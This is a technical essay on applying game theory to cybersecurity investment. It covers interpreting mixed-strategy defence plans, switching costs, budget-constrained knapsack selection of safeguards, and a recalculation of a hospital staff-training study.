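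Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, explained how mixed strategies can arise without anyone randomising. Each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the opponent can't see, so each player has a clear best move that the opponent can't predict. Suppose the indirect cost of strictness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 9 and 11 each month, and only the organisation knows the current figure. If the attacker picks A with probability 0.147, the organisation should be strict whenever the cost is below 10.14. This happens 4/7 of the time, so to an outsider the organisation appears to be following the Nash plan.

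The guarantee then depends on the attacker being unable to predict the private reasons. Osborne and Rubinstein object that behaviour of this kind is fragile, and give the example of a manager whose decisions depend on breakfast. A finance department that relaxes its checks whenever it is busy has a similar problem. Even if it relaxes them exactly 3/7 of the time, an attacker can guess that the end of the tax year is a good time to try.

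On another view, players do not randomise, and a player's mixed strategy is the other player's belief about what that player will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) take this view in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. They prove that in a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's beliefs, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

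This interpretation might help to explain equilibrium, but it's useless as investment advice. The 3/7 would describe how likely the attacker thinks the basic level is, and the defender could choose either level. Osborne and Rubinstein make the same complaint in general terms, saying that the theory then predicts only that each player picks some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. An organisation that chose the basic level on these grounds would risk a loss of 60.

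### Shares of time

An organisation could instead use the basic level for three weeks out of every seven and the strict level for the other four. This gives the right proportions, but a fixed rota is predictable. An attacker who knows the rota and attacks every week causes an average cost of 51.4, the same as one who sees the result of each lottery. An attacker who needs only one success can wait for a basic week. To keep the guarantee, the organisation has to choose the level by a new lottery each week.

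The level also has to be reversible, and its protection has to start and stop with it. Training fails this test because staff stay trained in the weeks when the plan calls for no training. The opposite problem comes up in a secure configuration plan by Fielder and colleagues, which puts probability 0.609 on building secure images of each operating system and 0.391 on also storing those images safely. They suggest always using the secure images but considering safe storage only about 40% of the time. An attacker who tampers with a stored image during the other 60% could get into every machine that staff later build from it, so part-time safe storage may achieve very little.

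### The cost of switching

The cost table leaves out the cost of changing levels. Rass, König and Schauer (2017) point out in *On the Cost of Game Playing* that this cost can give a player a reason to abandon the equilibrium mix. They argue for including it in the optimisation rather than dealing with it afterwards.

Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs*, show how to include it. Let s(j, k) be the cost of changing from level j to level k. If the defender draws a level independently in every round, the chance of drawing j and then k is p(j) × p(k). The average switching cost per round is therefore

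Σⱼ Σₖ p(j) p(k) s(j, k).

This term is quadratic because it contains products of the probabilities. The defender adds it to the cap v from the linear program and minimises the total under the same constraints. Independent draws matter because an attacker who sees the current level then learns nothing about the next one.

In the two-level example, suppose each change costs s in either direction. The level changes with probability 2 × 3/7 × 4/7, or about 0.49, so the Nash plan costs 42.9 + 0.49s per round. Being strict all the time costs 45 and needs no changes, so mixing is worth it only if s is below about 4.4. Above that, the best plan is to be strict all the time rather than to use a stricter mix, because every mix between the two plans costs more than at least one of them.

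Jumps like this make the problem hard to solve. Liuzzi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general, and commercial solvers failed to find provably optimal solutions even for test cases with 50 moves. A single safeguard with five levels is a much smaller problem.

Liuzzi and colleagues use a weighted average of the switching cost and the game's own cost, with the weight chosen by the analyst. *Repeated Games with Switching Costs* (2021) notes that this gives the same plans as adding the two costs, once the switching cost is rescaled. But the value of the averaged game falls towards 0 as the weight on switching grows, which can look like an improvement. If both costs are in money, adding them avoids this problem.

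Someone has to estimate the switching costs. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016), the experts who wrote the code for switching a web application between configurations entered the costs by hand. They assigned zero cost to keeping the same configuration and a high cost to changing the database, which requires restructuring and copying the data.

An organisation can save money by switching less often if the attacker's information is out of date. *Security from the Adversary's Inertia* (2018) gives the example of an intruder who sees where a guard is standing before entering a building but can't see the guard move afterwards. The defender can then stay at the current level more often, as long as an old observation gives the attacker almost no information about the present.

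Suppose that each month the organisation in the two-level example keeps its level with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws again from the Nash plan. This halves the number of changes. If each change costs 4, the results are:

| Policy | Expected cost of attacks and strictness | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict all the time | 45.0 | 0 | 45.0 |
| Fresh draw every month | 42.9 | 2.0 | 44.8 |
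| Keep or redraw; attacker's information is six months old | 43.0 | 1.0 | 44.0 |
| Keep or redraw; attacker's information is one month old | 47.1 | 1.0 | 48.1 |

How much loss the policy prevents depends on how old the attacker's information is, and a defender has few ways of finding that out. In this example, a wrong estimate of that age adds more loss than the policy can prevent.

### Shares of devices or staff

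Another option is to apply both levels at the same time, with basic protection on 3/7 of the devices and strict protection on 4/7. The assignments don't have to change from month to month, and an attacker who picks a device blindly faces strict protection 4/7 of the time, as in the lottery.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot tell which devices have which level. An attacker who finds a basic device and attacks A causes a loss of 60. The indirect cost on the strict devices adds 4/7 × 10 ≈ 5.7, so the organisation's total is 65.7, compared with at most 45 under strict protection everywhere.

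Panaousis and colleagues argue that watching the defender before attacking matters more for sophisticated criminals and states than for attackers who use bought tools. But some of those tools scan for unpatched machines, so an attacker can find the weak devices without studying the organisation.

Repeated attempts cause the same problem. With many devices, an attacker who tries three at random hits at least one basic device with probability 1 − (4/7)³, or 0.81. A phishing email to all staff reaches every untrained person, even if the attacker doesn't know who they are. If one success is enough for the attacker, the share reading gives much less protection than the game value suggests.

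The shares also have to hold within each group an attacker can target. Suppose a hospital has 20 receptionists and 80 nurses, and the plan trains 20% of users once and 80% every year. Giving all the receptionists the one-off training would match the percentages, but an attacker who chose receptionists would never meet anyone with yearly training. The plan requires one-off training for 4 receptionists and 16 nurses. And if a tenth of the people due for yearly training skip it, the share trained yearly falls from 80% to 72%.

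The expected-cost formula multiplies p(j) by q(i), which assumes that the level is independent of what the attacker picks. Many managers would sensibly want to give the strict level to the most important devices, as Panaousis and colleagues suggest for real-time scanning, but this breaks that assumption. It also conflicts with the model, in which all devices within a target are equally important.

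Suppose the two-level example covers seven devices of unequal value. At the basic level, the loss on A is 90 for four of them and 20 for the other three, which averages 60. The loss on B is 60 for the same four and 13.3 for the others, which averages 40. Strict protection removes two-thirds of the loss on A and an eighth of the loss on B, as before. If the four valuable devices get the strict level, then:

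- an attacker who picks a device at random and uses A causes an expected cost of 31.4, including the indirect cost
- an attacker who picks a valuable device and uses B causes a cost of 58.2.

Neither figure is close to 42.9. Protecting the valuable devices first is still better here than choosing the strict devices by lottery, which would give a loss of 61.4 if the attacker targets a valuable device. But the analyst should treat valuable and ordinary devices as separate targets and solve the game again, because the probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7 come from a table in which all devices are alike.

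### Coverage by network depth

Some levels are defined for the whole network, so a single device can't be "at level 2". Panaousis and colleagues have a plan of this kind for monitoring user accounts, [0, 0.4, 0.23, 0.37, 0], where the numbers are the probabilities of levels 0 to 4. To turn it into coverage, the analyst lists what each level means at each depth and adds up the probabilities:

| Level | Probability | Internet-facing machines | Middle layer | Private network |
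|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | basic | basic | basic |
| 2 | 0.23 | basic | basic | advanced |
| 3 | 0.37 | basic | advanced | advanced |
| Share with advanced protection | | 0% | 37% | 60% |

The private network has advanced protection at levels 2 and 3, so the probability is 0.23 + 0.37 = 0.60. The middle layer has it only at level 3, so the probability is 0.37. The instruction is therefore to use basic monitoring on all internet-facing machines and advanced monitoring on 37% of devices in the middle layer and 60% of devices in the private network. Basic monitoring means features built into the operating system and manual account reviews.

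This translation keeps the expected cost the same. An attacker who targets the private network meets advanced protection with probability 0.60, whether the organisation randomly draws one level for the whole network or covers 60% of the devices there. This assumes that protection at one depth doesn't affect the others, the organisation picks devices at random within each depth, and the attacker can't see which ones it picked. The innermost devices get the most protection because of how the levels are defined, not because devices are sorted afterwards.

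How the probabilities are read also affects the price. Panaousis and colleagues price a plan by averaging the prices of its levels, which gives 10.7 in their units for this plan. Level 3 alone costs about 12.2, calculated from the printed prices of their other plans. The average is reasonable if a supplier charges per device. But an organisation that draws levels by lottery has to be able to run level 3 whenever it comes up, so it may have to pay for all the software whatever the probability.

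### Degree of effort

Wu and Amin interpret the probability of securing a facility as the level of effort spent on it, where 1 means perfect security and 0 means none, and cost rises in proportion to effort. In the two-level example, this would mean a single setting four-sevenths of the way from basic to strict. If the losses and the indirect cost change in proportion to the setting, the loss is 37.1 on both A and B and the indirect cost is 5.7, for a total of 42.9.

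The advantage of this reading is that it doesn't depend on secrecy. Every device has the same setting all the time, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows that setting.

However, such a setting has to exist, and protection has to change in proportion to it. In a plan from Panaousis and colleagues, 47% of devices change passwords once a year and 53% every four months, an average of about two changes a year. Having every device change passwords twice a year would roughly match that average, but it may give more protection than the plan or less.

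It's better to add the intermediate setting to the cost table as its own level, with its own estimates, and solve again. For example, a medium setting might leave a loss of 35 on A and 36 on B, with an indirect cost of 5. Its total would be 40 on A and 41 on B, both less than 42.9, and the organisation could use it everywhere without randomising.

### Plans made of whole packages

A plan over whole packages is harder to follow. For a budget of 18, Fielder and colleagues solved the full game for seven safeguards and got a mix of four packages. Two of the safeguards are at level 0 in all four. The levels of the other five are:

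| Probability | Software inventory | Secure configuration | Malware defences | Application security | Administrator privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.230 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.355 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.413 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Fielder and colleagues interpret the probabilities separately for each safeguard, and not always in the same way. They suggest web application firewalls on "the top 23% of the system" for application security, and level 2 on the top 35.5% of devices for secure configuration. For the software inventory, which limits the programs people can run, they say that 41.3% could mean either a share of devices or how strict the limits are.

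Reading each column separately hides which safeguards the plan packages together. Suppose a manager ranks all the devices by importance and gives each safeguard to the most important ones, up to the share in its column. The top 23% of devices get all five safeguards, a combination that isn't in the plan. The bottom 23% get only malware defences and the first level of application security, which is less than any of the three main packages provides. An attacker who can find those devices faces a weaker defence than the game assumed.

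To follow the plan, the manager has to assign whole packages. For 30 devices, the probabilities come to 7, 11 and 12 devices for the three main packages. The fourth package would get 0.03 of a device, or about nine hours a year if the manager divided time instead, so the manager should drop it. Assigning packages by device works only for safeguards that protect devices individually, unlike a web application firewall.

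Fielder and colleagues worry that larger cases would produce plans too complex for people to follow correctly, which could leave a weaker defence than a simpler plan that is worse in theory. Their own interpretation is some evidence for this, since they designed the method and still treated the packages as separate percentages. At the same budget, the two-stage method gives a single fixed package, which a manager can follow without deciding how to interpret it.

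### Choosing a reading

An analyst can work through these steps for each safeguard:

1. Start from the saving over the best single level, which is 2.1 in the two-level example. No reading is worth more than that in extra administration, so if the saving is small, use the single level.
2. Check whether an attacker, or a tool the attacker can buy, could find out the level on a particular device or on a particular day. If so, don't rely on hiding it, and choose one level for everybody.
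3. Look for settings between the levels in the plan. If there are any, estimate their costs, add them to the table and solve again. The new plan may need little or no mixing.
4. If the safeguard works device by device or person by person, use shares. Apply them within each target, pick the devices or people by lottery and keep the list private. If the attacker can try many of them and needs only one success, go back to a single level.
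5. If the safeguard covers the whole organisation and is cheap to turn up and down, draw the level at random each period. Include the switching cost in the optimisation, and don't publish a rota.
6. If none of these fits, as with a system the organisation buys once and keeps for years, use the best single level.
7. Turn the shares into whole numbers and recalculate the worst case. With 30 devices, 13 get the basic level and 17 get the strict one, which raises the worst case only to 43.0.

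## Fitting the plans to a budget

A Nash plan covers one safeguard, but an organisation pays for all its safeguards out of one budget. The two-stage method of Panaousis and colleagues first uses the games to produce a list of priced plans for each safeguard, then uses a knapsack search to pick at most one plan from each list. The second stage follows *How to spend it* (Smeraldi and Malacaria, 2014), which treats security spending as a problem related to the knapsack problem and allows for safeguards that affect each other's benefits.

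### From games to a price list

For a safeguard with levels 0 to 4, one game allows levels 0 and 1, the next allows levels 0 to 2, and so on. Each game adds one plan to the list. Leaving the safeguard out is always an option and costs nothing.

The invented firm illustrates both stages. Its expected loss without safeguards is 40 in accounts and 30 in sales. One training session a year removes 25% of the loss in accounts and 20% in sales, and costs 2.5 in staff time. Four sessions a year remove 75% and 30%, and cost 10 in staff time. Suppose the trainer charges 2 per session and the firm can also buy an email filter for 3. The filter removes 20% of the loss in accounts and 50% in sales, but it blocks some genuine messages, which costs 5 in lost time.

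The games give three plans:

- If the firm allows at most one session, everybody attends one.
- If it allows up to four, the plan is the mix calculated earlier, with one session at probability 11/17 and four sessions at 6/17.
- The filter is on, because it lowers the total cost from 40 to 37 for accounts and from 30 to 20 for sales.

For the budget stage, each plan needs an efficacy on each target, averaged over its levels. The mixed training plan removes 11/17 × 25% + 6/17 × 75% = 43% of the loss in accounts and 24% in sales. Combining the training plans with the filter gives six packages:

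| Package | Averaged price | Price the firm would pay | Loss left on accounts | Loss left on sales | Total loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| One session | 2 | 2 | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Filter | 3 | 3 | 32 | 15 | 47 |
| Mixed training | 4.1 | 8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 45.9 |
| One session and filter | 5 | 5 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Mixed training and filter | 7.1 | 11 | 18.4 | 11.5 | 29.8 |

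When a package has two safeguards, the remaining loss is the original loss multiplied by the share that gets past each one. For example, one session and the filter leave 40 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 24 on accounts. The last three columns exclude staff time, as the method does at this stage.

### Paying for part of a level

The two price columns differ because Panaousis and colleagues and Panda and colleagues both price a plan as the sum of each level's price times its probability. For the mixed training plan, this gives 11/17 × 2 + 6/17 × 8 ≈ 4.1.

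A trainer wouldn't accept the averaged price, because trainers charge for each session however many people attend. If 6 people in every 17 attend four sessions, the firm has to pay for all four, so the plan costs 8. A firm with a budget of 5 that relied on the averaged price could choose mixed training and then find that it couldn't pay for it.

Panaousis and colleagues divide direct costs into capital costs (hardware and software) and system administrators' labour. Administrators' hours can usually be divided well enough, but many licences and servers can't. It is safer to count the fixed cost of everything the plan needs once and in full, and to weight only the costs per person or per device.

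This problem cannot appear in the prices that Fielder and colleagues use, because they estimate the price of a safeguard's top level from published repair costs and scale it down evenly for the lower levels, so half the levels always cost half the money. Léveillé and Jaskolka avoid the problem by never buying part of a control. In their military example, security awareness training takes $200,000 of a $950,000 budget, largely because of the cost of developing the course before anyone can attend it.

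### The weakest target or the total

With a budget of 8 and the prices it would actually pay, the firm has two serious options. Mixed training leaves 22.9 on each team, while one session plus the filter leaves 24 on accounts and 12 on sales.

Panaousis and colleagues judge a package by its weakest target, the one with the largest remaining loss. Write v(i) for the expected loss on target i without safeguards and E(s, i) for the efficacy of the plan chosen for safeguard s. They look for the affordable package that achieves

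minimise maxᵢ v(i) × [share of the loss that gets past all the chosen plans on i].

This favours mixed training, at 22.9 against 24. Panda and colleagues minimise the sum over all targets instead:

minimise Σᵢ v(i) × Πₛ [1 − E(s, i)].

This favours one session plus the filter, at 36 against 45.9. (Their printed formula has "max" here by mistake.)

The weakest-target rule gives up 11 on sales to save 1 on accounts. That makes sense if an attacker will strike once and can tell which team is worse protected. If the attacker will try both teams, as Panda and colleagues assume, the total loss is the better guide. But the total counts each team's loss once, so a firm whose accounts team gets three times as many attacks as sales should count the accounts loss three times.

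Attack records can supply such weights, though attackers may not keep to the recorded pattern. Khouzani, Malacaria and colleagues, in *Efficient Numerical Frameworks for Multi-Objective Cyber Security Planning*, compared plans built for a fixed pattern of attacks with plans built for attackers who move to the weakest spot. Plans built for the fixed pattern could do very badly once attackers adapted, even at fairly large budgets. Plans built for adaptive attackers suffered much less when attacks followed the fixed pattern. An organisation that isn't sure which kind of attacker it faces has some reason to start by planning for its weakest target.

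The weakest-target rule also produces many ties, because it ignores improvements to the other targets. Panaousis and colleagues break ties by choosing the cheapest package, reasoning that nobody would pay more for a defence that does no better. But a more expensive tied package may protect the other targets much better. Comparing the tied packages by total loss first, and only then by price, would show what the extra money buys.

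### Adding, multiplying or taking the best

Suppose one plan removes 20% of the loss on a target and another removes 30%. There are three common ways of combining them:

| Rule | Loss left | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 50% | The safeguards help each other, or stop different attacks |
| Multiply | 56% | Each safeguard stops its share of attacks independently of the other |
| Take the best | 70% | Attacks that get past the better safeguard also get past the other |

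Panaousis and colleagues add the safeguards' efficacies and cap the sum at 100%. Panda and colleagues multiply instead, which they describe as the more conservative choice. Khouzani and colleagues object that addition can rate a few imperfect safeguards as perfect protection. They think even multiplication can greatly overestimate a package's efficacy, because an attacker who has beaten one safeguard is probably skilled enough to beat the next. They introduced the "best-of" rule for this reason.

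The choice of rule can change what the firm buys. Under addition, one session plus the filter leaves 40 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.2) = 22 on accounts. This is less than the 22.9 left by mixed training, so the weakest-target choice at a budget of 8 switches to the session and filter. Under best-of, the same package leaves 30 on accounts, so mixed training is much better.

The best rule depends on the pair of safeguards. Training and filtering both act on fraudulent emails, and a message that fools the filter may well be good enough to fool people too, so best-of seems more accurate for that pair. Multiplying is more reasonable for patching and staff training, which fail for different reasons. An analyst who can't decide could compute the package under all three rules and see which safeguards appear every time.

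None of these rules makes the search hard for a small case, where a computer can check every package. For larger cases, the usual approach is an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. With x(s, k) equal to 1 if the organisation buys plan k of safeguard s, and 0 otherwise, the weakest-target problem with added efficacies is:

minimise z

subject to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v(i) × [1 − Σ E(s, k, i) x(s, k)] for every target i,

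total price ≤ budget, and exactly one plan per safeguard.

Products of efficacies aren't linear, but taking logarithms turns them into sums for the weakest target. Khouzani and colleagues found linear versions of all three rules (addition, best-of and multiplication), for both fixed and adapting attackers. In their case, with 27 safeguards, 37 weaknesses and about 10¹⁴ possible packages, a typical laptop found an exact optimum in a fraction of a second with addition, under ten seconds with best-of and under a minute with multiplication.

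### A firm of about thirty people

The 2014 case by Panaousis and colleagues shows what advice the method gives. Each safeguard needs four games, so each organisation profile takes 24. They scale prices so that all six safeguards at their highest level cost 100. These are the prices of the Nash plans for a firm that cares mostly about data loss:

| Safeguard | Weaknesses covered | Up to level 1 | Up to level 2 | Up to level 3 | Up to level 4 |
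|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring | 5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| Vulnerability scanning | 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Malware defences | 4 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Penetration tests | 10 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.4 |
| Control of administrator accounts | 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Data loss prevention | 5 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

At a budget of 17, the recommended plan costs 16.1. The firm should scan for vulnerabilities about once a month, run penetration tests twice a year and install basic data loss prevention. At a budget of 28, the recommended plan costs 27.8. The firm should buy account monitoring, malware defences and password management for administrator accounts, keep the monthly scans, cut penetration tests to once a year and drop data loss prevention.

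With a larger budget, the plan buys less of two safeguards, which looks odd. The paper doesn't give the efficacies, but its table of which safeguard covers which weakness suggests a simple explanation.

Penetration tests cover every weakness except cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and unrestricted file uploads. Data loss prevention is the cheapest safeguard that covers both of these. Together, the two safeguards cost 10.2, and no cheaper combination gives some protection against all twelve weaknesses. From the rest of the budget of 17, monthly scans take 1.7 and a second yearly penetration test takes about 4.2. The second test strengthens protection against four weaknesses that no other safeguard in the plan covers.

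Panaousis and colleagues check this against alternatives. With one penetration test a year, the firm could afford password management, at a total cost of 16.08. Three weaknesses would be better protected and eight worse, and one of the eight would become the weakest point. Replacing penetration tests with malware defences would leave missing authorisation checks and unnecessary privileges unprotected.

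With a budget of 28, the firm can afford two safeguards against every weakness. Only scanning and penetration tests protect against buffer overflows and missing authentication. Only account monitoring and penetration tests protect against missing authorisation, and only malware defences and penetration tests protect against unchecked code. So four of the six safeguards are necessary, but they leave cross-site scripting and path traversal (tricking a program into opening files it shouldn't) with one safeguard each. Password management at 4.1 would add a second for both, more cheaply than data loss prevention at 6.0. The five safeguards cost 26.8 at their lowest level, and most of the remaining budget goes to stricter account monitoring. A second penetration test no longer fits the budget. This agrees with the paper's report that the advice doesn't change between budgets of 22 and 26.

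Panaousis and colleagues give a different reason for preferring malware defences to data loss prevention. They argue that stopping an infection early matters more than making stolen data unreadable. That may be good security sense, but their model has no stages of attack, so this reasoning can't explain the result.

The advice for a budget of 28 has two practical problems. First, it uses an averaged price for account monitoring. If the firm has to pay in full for the highest level in that plan, the package costs about 29.3, which is over budget. Second, it ignores safeguards the firm already has. Panaousis and colleagues assume that in the worst case the firm has to replace or update its safeguards every year at a similar cost. But a firm that bought data loss prevention last year with its budget of 17 may only need to pay for its upkeep. If that upkeep is less than 4.1, keeping data loss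 prevention instead of buying password management gives the same two layers for less money. Khouzani and colleagues count only the running costs of safeguards already in place.

The expected damage stops falling at a budget of about 45, because the summed efficacies have reached the 100% cap and the model has no loss left to remove. Panaousis and colleagues say that any model with interacting safeguards would level off somewhere. That is probably true, but where it levels off depends on how the model combines efficacies. If efficacies multiply, the loss never reaches zero, and spending keeps helping until there is nothing left to buy against the weakest target. For example, if that target is a buffer overflow, only scanning and penetration tests help, and their most expensive plans cost 38.5 together. So a manager shouldn't assume that a budget of 45 makes the firm safe.

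### The two-stage method against its rivals

Fielder and colleagues compared the two-stage method with the full game and with a knapsack search over fixed levels. In their test case, all seven safeguards at their top level cost 82 in total.

Without indirect costs, the two-stage method and the knapsack gave the same advice at every budget, because the solution to each small game was the highest level allowed. The full game was never worse than either and often better.

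With indirect costs included, the full game generally had the lowest damage at the weakest target for small budgets. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2016), in *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment*, attribute this to its flexibility in combining safeguards. Between budgets of 27 and 32, the full game did worse than both other methods. At large budgets the two-stage method did best, and neither of the others fully protected the weakest target even with all the money available. The two-stage method's advantage grew with indirect costs.

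The comparison is biased towards the two-stage method, which Fielder and colleagues take it to support. They score all three methods by the expected damage at the weakest target, which is exactly what the second stage of the two-stage method minimises. The knapsack and the full game minimise damage plus indirect cost, so their plans will sometimes allow more damage to save staff time. When indirect costs are high, the two-stage method should score best almost regardless of whether its advice is better.

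The advice at a budget of 18 supports this reading. The two-stage method chose software inventory, secure configuration and control of administrator privileges, all at level 1, and malware defences at level 4. None of these plans mixes levels, so the same package was available to the knapsack at the same cost. The knapsack instead chose secure configuration and malware defences at level 2 and application security at level 1. The difference came from how each method scored the same packages. At a budget of 29 the two methods chose the same package, but the full game, which also had it available, gave it a probability of only 0.001.

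A fairer score would add indirect costs to the damage for all three methods. With the same payoffs and combination rule, the full game then can't do worse than the knapsack, because every affordable package is one of the defender's moves and the game's expected loss is at most the worst-case loss of any single move. The two-stage method could beat the full game only by mixing in packages that cost more than the budget, which is possible if only the average price has to fit the budget. Fielder and colleagues say that when indirect costs are low, the two-stage method does better than the knapsack at smaller budgets because its combinations have a lower direct cost. Some of that advantage may disappear if suppliers don't sell fractions of a safeguard.

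### Indirect costs in the second stage

Because the small games already include indirect costs, Fielder and colleagues leave those costs out of the budget stage. They also add them to the knapsack so that they can compare the two methods "in a fair manner".

However, each small game compares a safeguard's indirect cost with the loss it would remove if it were the only safeguard. Once others are in place, there is less loss left to remove, but staff lose just as much time. For the invented firm, the filter on its own saves 8 on accounts and loses 5 in staff time, so it is worth having. After mixed training, it saves only 4.6 on accounts and still loses 5 in staff time. With a budget of 11, the two-stage method buys both, because adding the filter lowers the remaining loss on the weakest target from 22.9 to 18.4. The firm therefore pays 3 for a filter that raises its worst-case loss, counting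 staff time, from 28.1 to 28.5.

The analyst adds the indirect cost of every chosen plan to the remaining loss on each target and ranks packages by the result.

### Plans that stop balancing

A more basic problem is that each plan comes from a game in which the attacker faces only one safeguard. Panaousis and colleagues define the attacker's probabilities for a defender who has only that safeguard. The 11/17 mix makes accounts and sales equally attractive to an attacker who faces only training. With the filter also in place, the remaining losses are 18.4 on accounts and 11.5 on sales, so the attacker targets accounts. The firm should then train more, because extra sessions help accounts most. The two plans together are therefore not an equilibrium of the whole game, and the value of the training game no longer caps the firm's cost.

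With a budget of 11, and counting staff time, the options compare like this:

| Package | Cost if accounts are attacked | Cost if sales are attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training alone | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Two-stage method: mixed training and filter | 28.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 |
| Four sessions for everybody, and filter | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Full game: filter always; one session with probability 0.17, four with 0.83 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

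The last three rows all cost 11 at the prices the firm would really pay. The two-stage method couldn't recommend four sessions for everybody because that plan isn't on its price list. The game over all three levels returned the mix, which replaced the fixed level. Adding the fixed levels to the list alongside the Nash plans fixes this and makes the search only slightly longer.

After choosing a package, the analyst can solve the games again. With the filter fixed, the losses before training are 32 on accounts and 15 on sales, and solving the training game gives one session with probability 0.17 and four with probability 0.83. In this example, that is already the full-game solution. With more safeguards, the analyst would re-solve each one's game in turn, holding the others fixed, until no mix changes. If efficacies multiply, no step can raise the worst-case loss, but the process may stop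 short of the best plan. The analyst must also price each new mix, because it may use a level that the old one didn't.

Khouzani and colleagues avoid the difficulty by choosing all the levels together. They warn that deciding on each safeguard separately can miss the best overall trade-off, and their programs count the indirect costs of the whole package. They argue for one fixed package with no probabilities, because a security plan stays in place for a long time while attackers quickly learn where it is weak. Their method scores money, staff annoyance and security risk separately and lists the packages that no other package beats on all three. The manager then chooses from the list. For the invented firm with a budget of 11, a manager who cares only about the worst case, including staff time, would choose four sessions for everybody and the filter, at 25.5. That is 1 more than the full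 game's value, but the firm doesn't have to keep anything secret.

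## A hospital training plan recalculated

Panda and colleagues tested the two-stage method on an illustrative hospital and reported that Nash plans cut the defender's costs by 28% to 53% on average, depending on the attacker and the simpler rule used for comparison. They published the efficacies, asset values, attack probabilities and training times, and the games are small enough to solve by hand. Solving them shows that the reported gains come from plans that never mix levels, and that in the study's own model the hospital would have done better with no training.

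### Three staff groups and two kinds of training

The attacker chooses one of three staff groups. IT staff have access to assets worth 100 (for example, $100,000), and their attack probability is 0.2. For clinical staff the figures are 50 and 0.5, and for administrative staff 25 and 0.8. Without training, the expected loss is therefore 20 for IT staff, 25 for clinical staff and 20 for administrative staff.

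The defender has two safeguards from a published catalogue of security controls. One is an awareness course with regularly updated content, which staff take once a year, twice a year or every month. The other teaches staff to recognise deceptive messages through tests, videos or games.

The indirect cost is staff time, in proportion to the size of each group. Panda and colleagues assume 30 clinical and 10 administrative employees for every IT employee, loosely following US hospital statistics. Their inputs are:

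| Safeguard and level | Efficacy for IT staff | Efficacy for clinical and administrative staff | Time: IT, clinical, administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, once a year | 0.35 | 0.3 | 1, 30, 10 |
| Course, twice a year | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2, 60, 20 |
| Course, every month | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12, 360, 120 |
| Tests | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1, 30, 10 |
| Videos | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2, 60, 20 |
| Games | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4, 120, 40 |

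All of these values are assumptions. Efficacy is slightly higher for IT staff because Panda and colleagues expect them to more readily adopt what they learn.

### The reported gains

Panda and colleagues solved four games. For each safeguard, one game stops at the middle level and the other includes all three. They then compared three ways of choosing a level:

- The Nash defender uses the equilibrium plan.
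- The Weighted defender gives each level a probability based on its payoffs, added up over the three groups.
- The Cautious defender always uses the highest level available.

Each defender faced three attackers. The Nash attacker plays the equilibrium strategy, the Weighted attacker picks groups in proportion to their asset values, and the Opportunistic attacker picks each group with equal probability. A computer simulated 1,000 attacks for each pairing and repeated this 25 times. These are the average reductions in the defender's cost that Panda and colleagues report for the Nash defender:

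| Attacker | Compared with the Weighted defender | Compared with the Cautious defender |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 42% | 53% |
| Weighted | 28% | 34% |
| Opportunistic | 33% | 43% |

Against the Nash attacker, the gain over the Cautious defender varies widely between games, from 28.57% to 87.07%. The Nash plan does worse than its rivals only in the game with tests and videos against the Weighted attacker, where it is about 2% behind, a difference Panda and colleagues call negligible.

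### The same gains from the cost table

Each entry in the cost table is the loss that remains after training plus that group's training time. For clinical staff and the yearly course, this is 25 × 0.7 + 30 = 47.5. The full table, with equal weights on loss and time, is:

| | Attack on IT staff | Attack on clinical staff | Attack on administrative staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, once a year | 14 | 47.5 | 24 |
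| Course, twice a year | 10 | 72.5 | 30 |
| Course, every month | 16 | 367.5 | 126 |
| Tests | 16 | 50 | 26 |
| Videos | 8 | 70 | 28 |
| Games | 12 | 132.5 | 50 |

The clinical column has the largest number in every row, so the attacker always picks clinical staff. The defender then needs only the smallest number in that column, which is 47.5 for the course and 50 for training on deceptive messages. Both are the lowest level. Comparing them with the highest level in each game gives:

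| Game | Nash plan | Highest level | Gain from the table | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course, up to twice a year | 47.5 | 72.5 | 34.48% | 34.48% |
| Course, up to every month | 47.5 | 367.5 | 87.07% | 87.07% |
| Tests or videos | 50 | 70 | 28.57% | 28.57% |
| Tests, videos or games | 50 | 132.5 | 62.26% | 62.26% |

The match to two decimal places is strong evidence that the study used equal weights and that all four Nash plans put probability 1 on the lowest level. The simulation is also unnecessary for this comparison, because neither side randomises and so every simulated attack on a given defender costs the same.

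The Nash plan's gain over simple rules here comes from saving staff time. Monthly courses leave a loss of 7.5 on clinical staff and take 360 units of their time, while the yearly course leaves a loss of 17.5 and takes 30 units. If only security losses mattered, the Cautious defender would beat the Nash plan in all four games. Panda and colleagues attribute the weak results of simple rules to their ignoring the opponent's strategy, but that can't be the reason here, because the attacker does the same thing whatever the defender chooses.

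The Weighted defender is also a poor baseline. Its formula divides each level's summed payoff by the total for all levels. Since every payoff is negative, the shares are positive, and the most expensive level gets the largest share. In the game with all three course frequencies, the summed costs are 85.5, 112.5 and 509.5, so the formula gives monthly courses a probability of 72%. No sensible manager would use this rule. A better baseline would be the single level with the lowest worst-case cost, which is the Nash plan, so the gain would be zero.

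### Adding the option of no training

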